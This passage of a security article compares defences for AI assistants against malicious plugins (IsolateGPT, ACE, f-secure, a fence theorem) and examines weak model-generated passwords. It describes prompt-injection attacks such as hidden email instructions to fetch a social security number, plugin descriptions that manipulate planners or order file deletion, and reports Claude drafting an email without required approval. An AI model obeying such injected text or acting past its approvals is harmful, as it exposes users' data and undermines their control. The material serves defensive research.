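Isolation is harder to apply to an assistant, whose plugins are useful partly because they share information. A completely isolated email plugin could not attach a file from a cloud drive. Plugins usually share information by putting their descriptions and results into one model's context, where text from any plugin can affect the others, as AMZPRO's description did.

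### The hub and its spokes

IsolateGPT has a central hub and a spoke for each plugin. The hub contains a planner, a language model that decides which plugins a request needs, and a memory of the user's interactions with all the plugins. It also contains an operator, an ordinary program with no language model, which passes messages along. Each spoke contains its plugin and its own operator, language model and memory. Wu and colleagues kept language models out of the operators so that instructions hidden in a plugin's text could not change how messages travel.

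A request goes through these steps:

1. The hub's operator receives the request. The planner reads it with the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available plugins.
2. The planner decides whether the request needs a plugin. If so, it names a main plugin and any others that might help. If several plugins could do the main job, the operator asks the user to choose.
3. The hub's memory supplies any data the plugin is likely to need, such as a name or travel dates. The operator asks the user's permission to share it.
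4. The operator starts the plugin's spoke and passes on the request with the approved data.
5. The spoke's model makes its own plan and calls the plugin. The reply travels back through both operators to the user.

A request that needs no plugin goes to a "vanilla" spoke, which has a model and a memory but no third-party code.

In the IsolateGPT prototype, the hub and the spokes run as separate processes, and the operating system limits what each process can do. A plugin can contact only its own web domain, and it needs the user's permission to send data there.

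### How plugins exchange data

Suppose the user wants to email a report stored on a cloud drive. The email spoke's model has a general list of functions that plugins might offer, but not a list of the plugins the user has installed. The spoke queries the hub for a function that retrieves files, and the hub returns the required request format. The email spoke fills in the request, the hub relays it to the cloud drive's spoke, and the file comes back through the hub. The user must consent to the query, the request and the response, unless an earlier permission covers them.

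The operators discard any message that doesn't fit the agreed format. This works well for dates and whole numbers, which leave little room for hidden instructions. A text field can hold almost anything, so Wu and colleagues rely on the user to inspect messages that contain one.

Through permission prompts, users decide which plugin should do a task, whether plugins may exchange data, and whether a plugin may send data to a remote server. They can give permission once, for a session or permanently, but they cannot give permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or buying something.

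A prompt also carries a warning if the request doesn't match the hub's plan. In their 2025 conference slides, Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of the latest email. The email contains hidden instructions to fetch a file with a social security number from the user's cloud drive. The hub's plan involves only the email plugin, so the request for the file doesn't match it.

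### Tests against a system without isolation

For comparison, the researchers built VanillaGPT, which had the same features but put all plugins in one shared context. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers ran 1,598 attacks on each. Two-thirds of the attacks came from an existing benchmark called InjecAgent, and the researchers added the rest.

| Goal of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded against VanillaGPT | Led to a permission prompt in IsolateGPT |
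|---|---|---|---|
| Make another plugin do something harmful | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal data held by another plugin | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data held by the system | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. When an attack on IsolateGPT led to a prompt, it could succeed only if the user approved, and the researchers did not test what users would do. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if users always refused, to 7.6%, if they always approved. All of these prompts carried a warning. The benchmark contained only attacks, so it did not measure how often legitimate requests would trigger the same warning, and users may learn to ignore a warning that appears too often.

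About four-fifths of the attacks that failed against IsolateGPT also failed against VanillaGPT, so isolation doesn't explain every failure. Often, GPT-4 recognised the malicious instructions and did not follow them.

The researchers also built four case studies. In one, a malicious ride-hailing plugin instructed the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. VanillaGPT reported the inflated fare, but IsolateGPT reported the correct one because the instruction stayed in the malicious plugin's spoke. However, in *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) later got IsolateGPT to report an inflated fare by placing instructions in the malicious plugin's output.

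Another case resembled the problem with Magic, the plugin that received health details along with a travel request. A user gave medical information to a health plugin, then asked a travel plugin to book a flight. VanillaGPT gave the travel plugin information about the user's heart surgery and asthma. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and when the researchers refused, it shared none of that information. The travel plugin then had to ask the user for the details it needed.

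### What isolation costs in time

Isolation did not make the assistant perform noticeably worse. On 103 test requests, the systems with and without isolation both got every final answer right when the task needed one plugin or several independent ones, and 95% right when plugins had to work together. When no plugin was involved, their answers were about equally close to the expected text.

IsolateGPT was slower, especially with several plugins:

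| Type of request | Number | VanillaGPT, average | IsolateGPT, average | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One plugin | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several plugins | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Several plugins working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests. That figure depends heavily on the mix of requests, since 62 of the 103 needed at most one plugin. The tasks were also artificial. In the test with several plugins, each plugin typed a single letter of the alphabet.

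Nearly all the extra time went on planning and retrieving data from memory, which the hub and the spokes each do separately. The prototype started every spoke from scratch, so a system in regular use should be faster. Newer models also respond faster than the 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the tests. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

The researchers had the system approve every permission prompt automatically, so these times do not include the seconds a person would spend reading each one.

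### What the prompts cost in attention

IsolateGPT's protection depends on people reading the prompts, and experience with coding agents suggests that many won't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so approving them isn't a mistake, but it can become a habit.

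Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, people reviewing commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the data to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the result. People may catch more with IsolateGPT's prompts, because these concern data instead of technical commands and flag requests that don't fit the plan.

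Permanent permissions reduce the number of prompts, but a plugin that later turns malicious keeps its access. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict users' answers instead. They asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various situations, and trained a system that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Such a system could spare users many prompts, but it would not protect someone who wants to use a malicious plugin, because it would correctly predict that they would grant access.

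Commercial assistants have the same difficulty. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five and found that four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. They also found that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that action to "Needs approval".

### Dana's password request in IsolateGPT

If Dana asked for a Larchmail password in IsolateGPT, the hub's planner would read the request and still rely on developers' own descriptions of the available plugins, including QuickText's. QuickText's description accurately lists password generation, so the planner would have good reason to choose it over a vanilla spoke.

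Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the descriptions before the planner reads them. Li and colleagues manipulated IsolateGPT's planner with an instruction to exclude a competitor. Vetting might remove such an instruction, but QuickText's description contains nothing that vetting would remove.

IsolateGPT would protect Dana better than an ordinary host if she had also installed a trustworthy password generator. If the planner identified both plugins as suitable, the hub would prompt her to choose one, and she could make that choice permanent. To receive the request without Dana choosing it, QuickText would have to make the planner exclude the trustworthy generator.

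Suppose Dana has only QuickText. The hub would ask her permission before passing QuickText the request and any stored data, so she would learn that a plugin was about to handle the request, which a normal chat reply can hide. If the hub also proposed to share her email address, she could refuse, and QuickText's author would have to find her user name some other way. But the request itself names Larchmail, and she would probably see no reason to withhold that.

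Dana could not tell from the prompt whether QuickText generates passwords honestly. The prompt would not include a warning, because the hub's own plan called for QuickText, and she might find the lack of one reassuring.

The limits on network access would not help if QuickText runs on its developer's server. That server is on the one domain the plugin may contact, and Dana has to allow the contact to get a password. If QuickText runs on her computer, it needs her permission to send a recorded password to the developer. Dana could refuse, but the developer might have given a plausible reason for the request, such as checking the password against a list of leaked ones. If QuickText returns a precomputed password, Dana would see no such request, because the developer already knows the password.

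The operators would then deliver the password like any other text. Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to stop plugins from controlling one another or stealing data. They excluded attacks that take place entirely within one plugin, such as a rigged password generator.

IsolateGPT protects a password much better when QuickText didn't generate it. Suppose Dana gets a password from an honest generator and later uses QuickText to capitalise a heading. In a shared conversation, the model could include the password in that call. In IsolateGPT, QuickText's spoke would receive only the request about the heading and whatever data Dana approved. QuickText also couldn't use its description to make the honest generator produce a shorter password, as in tool shadowing, because that description would never reach the generator's model.

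The password would still be in the hub's memory, which stores every interaction. If Dana asked QuickText to tidy up the whole conversation, the hub might offer to share the password along with the rest, and she would have to notice it in the permission prompt.

### Whether later systems adopted the design

Wu and colleagues released their code. They also worked with LlamaIndex, which makes tools for building AI applications, to offer IsolateGPT as a ready-made package, according to WashU Engineering's *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems*. Popular agents still use the shared context.

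Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents that accept third-party skills: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put the results of successive tools into one model context, and none deliberately keeps one tool's text away from the next. IronClaw does run tools in a restricted environment, except those it reaches through an MCP server, and NemoClaw puts the entire agent in a sandbox. These measures protect the user's computer, but a plugin inside the sandbox can still influence how the model uses other plugins.

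Commercial coding agents also use sandboxes, but often to separate tasks from one another, whereas IsolateGPT separates the plugins within a task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents like Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with its own files and network restrictions.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader move towards boundaries that the system enforces, instead of written instructions that a model may not follow. One example is ceLLMate, which confines agents that operate a web browser by controlling the requests they send to websites. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups ceLLMate with IsolateGPT.

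*SPA* (2026) comes closer to IsolateGPT's treatment of plugins. It can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access and a read-only file system, and it gives untrusted text only to a separate model that cannot call tools.

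## ACE, which plans before it reads plugin descriptions

IsolateGPT's hub-and-spoke design keeps plugins apart while they run, but its planner reads all their descriptions together before choosing among them. Li and colleagues, at Northeastern University, exploited this with two fare-calculating plugins, MetroHail and QuickRide. They edited QuickRide's description to include an instruction to use QuickRide instead of MetroHail. When the user asked for the fare from Main Street to Elms Avenue and named both plugins, the planner left MetroHail out, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare of $54.

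The researchers call this planner manipulation. A description can also add steps to a plan. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues give the example of a maths plugin whose description tells the assistant to delete all the user's files. When the user asks the assistant to email a file, it deletes them all. They also attacked IsolateGPT through QuickRide's output, once with a false warning that made it abandon the request and once with the competitor's inflated fare mentioned earlier.

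The proposed alternative is ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. It is designed on the assumption that an attacker may control everything about a plugin, including its name, description, schema, code and output.

### Planning without the plugin list

In ACE's first phase, a language model called the abstract planner receives the user's request but no information about the installed plugins. The host can add a trusted note about the setting, for example that the assistant answers questions from a database, as long as the note contains no plugin text.

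The planner first invents the tools that the request seems to need. Li and colleagues call these abstract apps. Each has a name, a description and defined input and output types, but no working code. For a request to summarise a file, the planner might invent one app that loads a document and another that summarises text.

ACE then writes a short program that calls the abstract apps, in a restricted version of Python. The program can contain loops and if-statements, but it can't open files or load any library except the one for mathematics. Every variable has a fixed type. These restrictions make it easier for ordinary software to work out in advance where each piece of data could go.

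The finished program determines which steps can happen and in what order. A plugin's description can't add or remove a step, because the planner writes the program without seeing any descriptions.

### Matching the plan to installed plugins

In the second phase, the concrete planner finds an installed plugin for each abstract app. It first discards plugins whose descriptions differ too much in meaning from the abstract app's. A language model then compares the abstract app with each remaining plugin in turn and decides whether they match. If they do, the model writes code to convert between their formats, for instance by joining a folder name and a file name into the single path the plugin expects.

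The model never compares two plugins with each other, so QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail. When the researchers tried the same attack on ACE, the user got both fares, 51.4 from MetroHail and 54.0 from QuickRide. The wording of the request helped, because the user named both services and the planner invented an abstract app for each. If the user had asked only for "a fare", the planner might have invented a single fare calculator, and ACE would have had to choose between the plugins.

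When several plugins match, ACE checks where the data would go and how much access each plugin needs.

The data-flow rules use labels such as medical, financial and personal. The user labels the request and the sources of data, and each plugin has a clearance, the set of labels it may receive. Before running anything, ACE applies two rules to every plugin call:

- labels on all the inputs, combined ⊆ the plugin's clearance
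- labels on the output = the plugin's clearance

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". In one example, ACE rejects a plan that loads bank details, labelled financial, and passes them to an email plugin cleared only for personal data. The second rule assumes that a plugin's output may contain anything the plugin is allowed to read.

ACE also looks for indirect leaks. If a program sets a variable to 0 or 1 depending on the first character of a secret, the variable reveals something about the secret without containing a copy of it, so ACE gives the variable the secret's label. For a loop, ACE repeats the analysis until the labels stop changing, because a variable that is empty on the first pass may contain bank details on the second.

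Li and colleagues note that the check can't detect a leak if the user doesn't label the data correctly. They also give no formal guarantee that their analysis catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

The other check favours plugins with fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. ACE ranks one plan above another only if the first plan's privileges are a strict subset of the second's. A plan that needs only network access therefore ranks above one that needs both network and file access, but ties with one that needs only file access. ACE breaks ties at random.

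### Running each step in a container

In the third phase, a program called the orchestrator runs each plugin in its own container, an isolated environment with only the privileges the plugin needs. The plugin receives the arguments for its step and can't contact other plugins. The plan runs in a separate container and can call plugins only through the orchestrator.

When a plugin returns a result, the orchestrator checks its type and treats it as data. No language model reads it to decide what to do next. In the fare tests, QuickRide returned a false warning as text where the plan expected a number, so the user saw a type error for QuickRide and the correct fare for MetroHail.

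A password is supposed to be text, so the type check would accept one from QuickText.

### How ACE performed in tests

The researchers tested ACE on InjecAgent, the benchmark that supplied most of the attacks on IsolateGPT. In each of its 1,054 cases, a plugin the user needs returns text containing instructions to call an attacker's plugin. ACE never called the attacker's plugin, whichever language models it used, because it completes its plan before the malicious text arrives. For comparison, the researchers adapted the benchmark to a small model trained to ignore instructions in data, and 7% of the attacks succeeded.

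A perfect score here is little evidence that ACE protects against a dishonest password generator. A run counted as secure if ACE did not call the attacker's plugin, whether or not the plugin it was supposed to call returned an honest result. The attacks also came through plugin output rather than descriptions, so the evidence that ACE resists malicious descriptions comes mainly from its design and the fare example.

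Results from a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, are more relevant to passwords. In 2,000 trials, ACE called an attacker's plugin three times. In one case, the user wanted to evaluate an investment, the planner created an abstract app for analysing market data, and the concrete planner matched it to the attacker's market analysis tool. Li and colleagues did not count these calls as security violations, because the plugins suited the tasks and the hidden instructions had not caused the calls. By the same standard, ACE would be working correctly if it called a rigged password generator for a password request.

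ACE also has to complete ordinary tasks. On InjecAgent, it called the expected plugin without an error in 85.3% of cases when GPT-4o did the planning and o3-mini did the matching. The rate was about 60% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5 did both.

ACE sometimes fails because it plans without seeing the available plugins. When a user asked it to "find my future flight", the planner invented a tool for finding future flights. The installed plugin searched existing reservations, which was probably what the user meant, but the matching model rejected it because its description differed from the invented tool's. Li and colleagues suggest that users could avoid such failures by making more detailed requests.

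The researchers also used a tool-use benchmark that checks the final result:

| Task | Correct with GPT-4o | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Average time with GPT-4.1 | Average cost with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a word with one tool | 100% | 95.0% | 11.7 seconds | $0.01 |
| Typing a word with 26 tools | 80.0% | 80.0% | 21.0 seconds | $0.27 |
| Answering questions from a database | 81.0% | 85.7% | 14.7 seconds | $0.10 |

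Matching takes more computation as the number of plugins grows because the matching model may have to compare every abstract app with every plugin. Ten abstract apps and 26 plugins could require 260 comparisons, though the initial filter removes some.

On the one-tool task, ACE took less than a third as long as IsolateGPT, but IsolateGPT's designers used an older, slower model. ACE also does less, because it handles one request at a time. ACE's designers left multi-request conversations and suites of related plugins for future work.

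### Dana's password request in ACE

Suppose Dana asks ACE for a 16-character Larchmail password. The abstract planner might produce a program that calls no plugin and contains the password as fixed text. In that case, QuickText's description couldn't make ACE call it, however insistent the wording. A description like AMZPRO's couldn't alter the password either, because the planner would never read it. The password would still have the weaknesses of one composed by a language model.

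The planner is more likely to invent a password generator. Its program can't generate a random password because the restricted language provides no source of random numbers. The planner's standing instructions also allow it to invent no tools, but tell it to make sure that it uses one "if applicable". A plausible plan would be:

```
def main():
    password: str = PasswordGenerator(length=16)
    display(password)
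    return password
```

This plan already gives QuickText less information than an ordinary host would. QuickText's schema has a field for the site name, but the plan supplies only a length. Unless the planner also included "Larchmail", the conversion code would have no site name to pass on, and QuickText's author would have to find out some other way which site the password was for.

The concrete planner would probably match `PasswordGenerator` to QuickText, because QuickText's description fits and the matching model is instructed to "match the tools if at all possible". If QuickText were the only generator installed, ACE would call it and show Dana the result.

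Dana might not notice that a plugin was involved. IsolateGPT would have shown her a permission prompt before sending QuickText the request. Li and colleagues consider such prompts tiring and designed ACE to rely on them less. Dana would therefore depend on the host to show her which plugin it had used.

### Whether the ranking would exclude QuickText

If Dana had also installed an honest generator, the matching model should accept both plugins, and the privilege ranking could decide between them. The outcome would depend on how QuickText's author planned to learn the password:

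| QuickText's method | Against an honest generator with no privileges | Against an honest generator with network access |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded password, which requires network access | ACE chooses the honest generator | ACE chooses at random |
| Precomputed password, which requires no privileges | ACE chooses at random | ACE chooses QuickText |

The ranking can exclude a plugin that records passwords, because the plugin needs network access to send them to its author. Developers declare the privileges their plugins need, but QuickText's author couldn't gain by leaving out network access, since the container would then block the plugin from sending the passwords.

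The ranking doesn't protect against precomputed passwords and can make the result worse. An honest generator might use the network to check its passwords against a list of leaked ones, and ACE would rank it below a dishonest generator that needs no access to anything.

Choosing at random is still better than choosing by description. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a tool with a tuned description usually beat a genuine one, whereas two tied plugins in ACE would each get half the requests. An attacker could increase their share by getting Dana to install more malicious plugins. Three malicious generators tied with one genuine generator would receive three-quarters of the requests.

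The matching model also reads each plugin's description, so an attacker could try to write one that gets an unsuitable plugin accepted. Matching in pairs prevents a description from ruling out a competing plugin, but the description could still help its own plugin.

Li and colleagues suggest extending the ranking to always put plugins signed by trusted providers first. This would protect Dana if she had installed a generator from such a provider, and it would partly reserve secret generation for trusted code.

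### Why the data-flow rules don't make the password secret

The data-flow rules wouldn't detect the problem. Suppose Dana labels her request "personal" and QuickText has clearance for personal data. The number 16 takes on the request's label, so QuickText may receive it, and ACE labels the password "personal". Both rules hold, even if QuickText's author can calculate the password.

The label controls where the password may go after QuickText returns it, so within the plan, ACE wouldn't pass it to a plugin without clearance for personal data. But the label doesn't record who could already predict the password.

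Limiting the input to the number 16 protects Dana's other secrets but not the password, because the password's secrecy depends on how the plugin produced it. Neither ACE nor IsolateGPT examines how the plugin does this.

A host could add a "credentials" label and clear only certain generators to handle it. Without that clearance, QuickText would fail the first rule. The protection would depend on whoever decided which generators to trust, and that person might clear QuickText too if they relied on its description.

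### f-secure, which trusts plugin descriptions

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an earlier design, f-secure, that also keeps untrusted text away from the planner. The planner writes one structured step at a time, based on the user's request and the steps so far. A security monitor checks each step against rules about information flow, and an executor that follows fixed rules carries it out. To summarise a document, for example, the executor starts a separate language model, so instructions hidden in the document don't reach the planner.

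However, Li and colleagues point out that f-secure treats plugin descriptions and schemas as trusted. An instruction such as the one in QuickRide's description could therefore influence the plan. ACE reads the same instruction only at the matching stage, when it can no longer change the steps.

The distinction matters most when a description contains a lie or a command. QuickText's description contains neither, and the plugin works as its developer describes, except that it doesn't keep the result secret. Both f-secure and ACE could therefore call it for a password.

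### A proof about revoking tools

A host can also limit the damage from untrusted text by taking tools away once the assistant has read it, which is known as a fence. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), Alice asks an assistant to summarise an email. The assistant has already looked up her account number, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with that number in it. If the host revokes the web-fetching tool when the assistant reads the email, the model can still attempt the call, but the host denies it.

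Dongol judges an assistant by comparing it with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real assistant is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals nothing about secrets beyond what an attacker could learn through the reference version. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing new, but one that obtains a password-reset code reveals something the reference version would not.

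The main theorem is that an assistant is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if, as soon as the assistant reads untrusted text, the host permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The host silently denies each injected call, so an attacker sees the same messages the reference version would send. The proof checker Isabelle verified the result.

The theorem applies when each injection consists of a single call and the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, independent of any secret and of the host's decisions. The attacker may see the contents and order of messages but not their timing. If a run may never end, the model must also eventually stop obeying injections.

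The timing of the fence also matters. If the assistant revokes its sending tool only after reading an email, an injection in the email can use the tool first to send private data already in memory. Revoking the tool before reading prevents this, but it can also prevent useful work, such as replying to the email. Dongol's criterion doesn't count that lost work as a failure, because the reference version loses the same tool.

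One of Dongol's counterexamples supports the way ACE handles if-statements. In it, the host checks the labels on outgoing values but ignores the conditions that determine which value is sent. The assistant sends 0 or 1, both harmless alone, but the choice between them reveals private data. ACE's rules would label the choice as well as the data.

The fence theorem does not cover a deceptive result from a tool that the plan properly called. In Dongol's model, a call returns only whether the host allowed it, and an attacker's text arrives through separate reads. Dongol explicitly excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, which would include a generator that receives a password length. The theorem also does not cover malicious tool descriptions or planner mistakes.

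The attack would still fall outside the guarantee if QuickText's reply were treated as a separate piece of untrusted text. The theorem protects secrets that the assistant reads from trusted sources or already has in memory. Untrusted text counts as the attacker's own input, so a password from QuickText would not be a protected secret. The reference version would follow the same plan and receive the same password. A fence could stop instructions in QuickText's reply from making the assistant send Dana's email address to the plugin's author, but the author would still know the password.

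## Generating a password where no plugin can see or supply it

IsolateGPT and ACE choose a password generator by comparing the request with plugins' descriptions. The obvious way to avoid this is to have the model write the password itself, since it can produce a random-looking string without calling anything.

### Passwords composed by the model

*Vibe Password Generation*, an early 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, found that passwords generated by language models are weak. The researchers sent Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. No password repeated a character, although most random passwords of that length would.

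Passwords from other models also followed patterns. GPT-5.2 often suggested several passwords at once, and the first in each reply nearly always began with "v". Of 50 passwords from Gemini 3 Flash, 41 began with "K" or "k". Strength meters did not detect these patterns, and the password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits.

Irregular estimated the entropy in two ways, using passwords of different lengths:

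| Model | Length | Source of the probabilities | Estimated entropy | Entropy if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 characters | How often each character appeared at each position in the 50 passwords | About 27 bits | About 98 bits |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 characters | The model's own probabilities for each character of one password | About 20 bits | About 120 bits |

The last column assumes a set of 70 characters (26 capitals, 26 lowercase letters, ten digits and eight symbols). Each random character adds log2(70), or about 6.13 bits, so 16 of them make 98 bits. The 20-bit estimate should be compared with the 120 bits of a longer password, not with 98.

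Both estimates use Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes. Min-entropy, the worst-case measure applied to QuickText earlier, depends only on how likely the attacker's best guess is to be right. Claude's most common password made up 36% of the sample, so the min-entropy is −log2(0.36), or about 1.5 bits. An attacker who knew that someone had used this model and this prompt could get in on the first try about a third of the time, and a limit on failed logins would not prevent it.

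Dana's risk would probably be lower. Her request includes a length and a site, which could change which passwords the model generates most often, and Irregular used a cloud service without the standing instructions in Claude's own apps. But anyone with access to a model can collect the passwords it generates most often, while only QuickText's author can predict the passwords QuickText supplies.

Raising the model's temperature setting makes unlikely outputs more common, but it doesn't solve the problem. Irregular ran its main test at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest that Claude allowed, the most common password from that test still appeared twice in ten runs.

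### Later tests of randomness in models

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models all favoured some characters over others when asked for random 16-character strings drawn from 95 characters. Across 1,000 strings each, Claude Opus 4.6 used only 68 of the 95 characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used 29.

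Models repeat whole sequences, which weakens their passwords more than a small character set does. Another model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, kept starting its supposedly random strings with the same eight characters. By contrast, sixteen characters chosen evenly and independently from a set of only 29 would still have about 78 bits of entropy.

The researchers reduced the bias by having a model write two strings and compare them character by character. Each comparison produces a 0 or a 1. They designed the method for simulations and similar tasks. With two 16-character strings, it has only 65,536 possible results, so it could contribute at most 16 bits of entropy to a password.

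Language models also struggle to produce random numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed on every distribution. Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) that the bias persisted even at extreme temperature settings. In two model families, versions that had not been trained to act as assistants chose digits much more evenly, so assistant training may make the problem worse.

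### Having the model call a random number generator

A model can call a program that uses proper randomness instead of composing the password itself, as several readers pointed out in comments on Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026). One compared predictable passwords to arithmetic, which models used to do badly, and expected the problem to be just as fixable.

Some assistants already do this, though not reliably. Irregular tested coding agents, which can run commands on the user's computer. When asked to "generate" a password, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called OpenSSL, a standard cryptography program, but when asked to "suggest" one, it wrote the password itself. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes didn't. Irregular published no rates, but its tests give some evidence about how often a model hands over a password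 request it could answer alone, a question the MCP benchmarks left open.

Agents also create passwords that nobody requested. When asked to set up a "secure" database server, some agents often generated the password properly, but when the request left out that word, the model could make one up itself. Irregular searched GitHub for typical fragments of model-written passwords and found dozens of matches.

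Even when a model calls a random number generator, it may set the generator up badly. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemini models wrote short Python programs to pick random numbers, but the results barely varied, probably because each run began from the same internal state, or seed. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed improved the distribution, but such a seed would be unsafe for passwords. If the clock counted microseconds and an attacker knew the minute when the program ran, the attacker would have only 60 million seeds to try, or about 26 bits. The iotaseed.io thief deliberately exploited the same weakness by supplying the seeds. A password generator should instead use the operating system's cryptographic randomness, which Python programs can reach through the `secrets` module.

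Another reader of the blog noted that a model may have access only to a backdoored generator, as in Dana's case. One commenter proposed replacing passwords in training data with instructions to make an MCP call. This would stop models from making up passwords themselves, but it would also send more requests to plugins like QuickText.

A password can leak even if its generator isn't malicious. OpenAI offers developers a hosted shell in which a model can run commands, but a password generated there would normally come back as text in the model's context. A later plugin call could then expose it, as with the credentials sent to PDF Exporter.

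### How a host could reserve password requests

A host can avoid both problems by sending the request to a trusted generator and keeping the result out of the conversation. The trusted generator could come from the host, the operating system or a password manager, and must use cryptographic randomness. For Dana's Larchmail request, the process could work like this:

1. The host checks whether the request calls for a new secret. Like ACE's abstract planner, the program doing the check reads Dana's words but no plugin descriptions.
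2. If it does, the host blocks calls to other plugins and contacts the trusted generator. The model may pass on Dana's preferred length and characters, but the host enforces a minimum strength.
3. The generator creates the password and saves it in Dana's password manager under Larchmail's web address.
4. The model receives a reference such as `larchmail-login-1`. This is only a label, and nobody can calculate the password from it.
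5. When Dana signs up, her password manager checks the web address, asks for her approval and fills in the password.

QuickText would receive neither the request nor the password, so its author could neither record passwords nor supply precomputed ones. If Dana later asked QuickText to tidy up the whole conversation, it would receive the label but not the password. The minimum length in step 2 would also stop another plugin's description from causing the model to ask for a very short password.

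The reference protects the password only if no program prints the real value. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 17,022 skills and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities to debug logging. Developers print values while debugging, and agent software often feeds this output to the model. The password manager should therefore fill in the password itself, without passing it through a skill or script.

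Under this design, a plugin with a prompt hook could still read Dana's request and learn that she uses Larchmail, unless the host ran its check first and skipped the hook. Malware with full access to her computer could also attack the password manager directly, as the Beretta stealer did with KeePass.

Concentrating password generation in one place also means that a flaw like the one in the `bx` wallet tool would affect everyone who relied on that generator. But reviewers can examine a few trusted generators much more closely than thousands of plugins.

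### Requests the host might misread

The host will sometimes miss a request for a secret. Dana might write "suggest something for the login" or ask for an application whose database needs a password she never mentions. The host will also flag some requests by mistake, such as a question about password policy or a request for a fictional spy's password.

When few messages ask for a new secret, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for a new secret, and the host detects 99% of those but also flags 1% of all other messages. It would then raise about ten false alarms for every real request.

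The host should therefore respond in a way that causes little inconvenience when it misjudges a request. It could withhold plugins, let the model answer in text and show a button for creating a password. Someone asking about password policy would still get an answer, a novelist could ignore the button, and a user who wanted a plugin could choose it explicitly.

Requests that go undetected need a second check when someone uses the secret. Browsers can often detect the password field on a sign-up page and offer to fill it. If Dana pasted in a password from QuickText, her password manager could detect that it hadn't generated that password and offer a replacement. This check doesn't depend on how she worded her request.

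Code needs a different check because a coding agent can write a password into a configuration file without using a web form. Irregular recommends technical controls that block or override such passwords, with written instructions to the agent as a secondary measure. A host could scan the agent's changes for hard-coded secrets and replace them with references. Wallet phrases are harder to catch because a user might copy one from the chat onto paper.

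### Choosing another password manager

Reserving password requests for the host's own generator would be simple, but it would give the platform power to steer people towards its own password manager, a form of the self-preference that Iqbal and colleagues warned about. Many people already use another manager and would not want their logins split between two.

The host could instead let the user choose a password manager in its settings, as phones do. It would send every reserved request to that manager, regardless of other plugins' descriptions. Installing a plugin would not change the setting, so Dana could install QuickText to count words without letting it create her passwords.

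QuickText's author could still ask Dana to select it. The host could limit the choice to products from verified developers whose generators had passed a code review. It could also require a new review before an updated generator could run. Remote generators would not qualify, since their code can change unnoticed. The review would need public criteria, or the platform could use it to exclude competitors.

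### Showing who created the password

Dana needs to know whether a password came from her password manager, the model or QuickText. The model's reply alone can't establish this, because it might be wrong or repeat a plugin's false claim.

The host should put this information in a part of the screen that neither the model nor a plugin can alter. For a reserved request, it could show the password manager's name and a note that the assistant has not received the password. If a plugin returned a password despite the check, the host could label it "Supplied by QuickText" and offer to replace the password. This label must stay outside the interactive panels that MCP servers can now provide, because a malicious server could draw an imitation inside its own panel.

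Similar rules already exist for requests that go to the user. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the applications people use, requires those applications to identify the agent asking for information and to show a link's address before opening it. Labelling results would apply the same idea to information coming back.

### Replacing a placeholder in the browser

A password can also be stolen after a password manager fills it in, because scripts on the web page and some browser extensions can read it. Urban VPN Proxy, the extension that copied people's chats, had this kind of access to AI assistants' pages.

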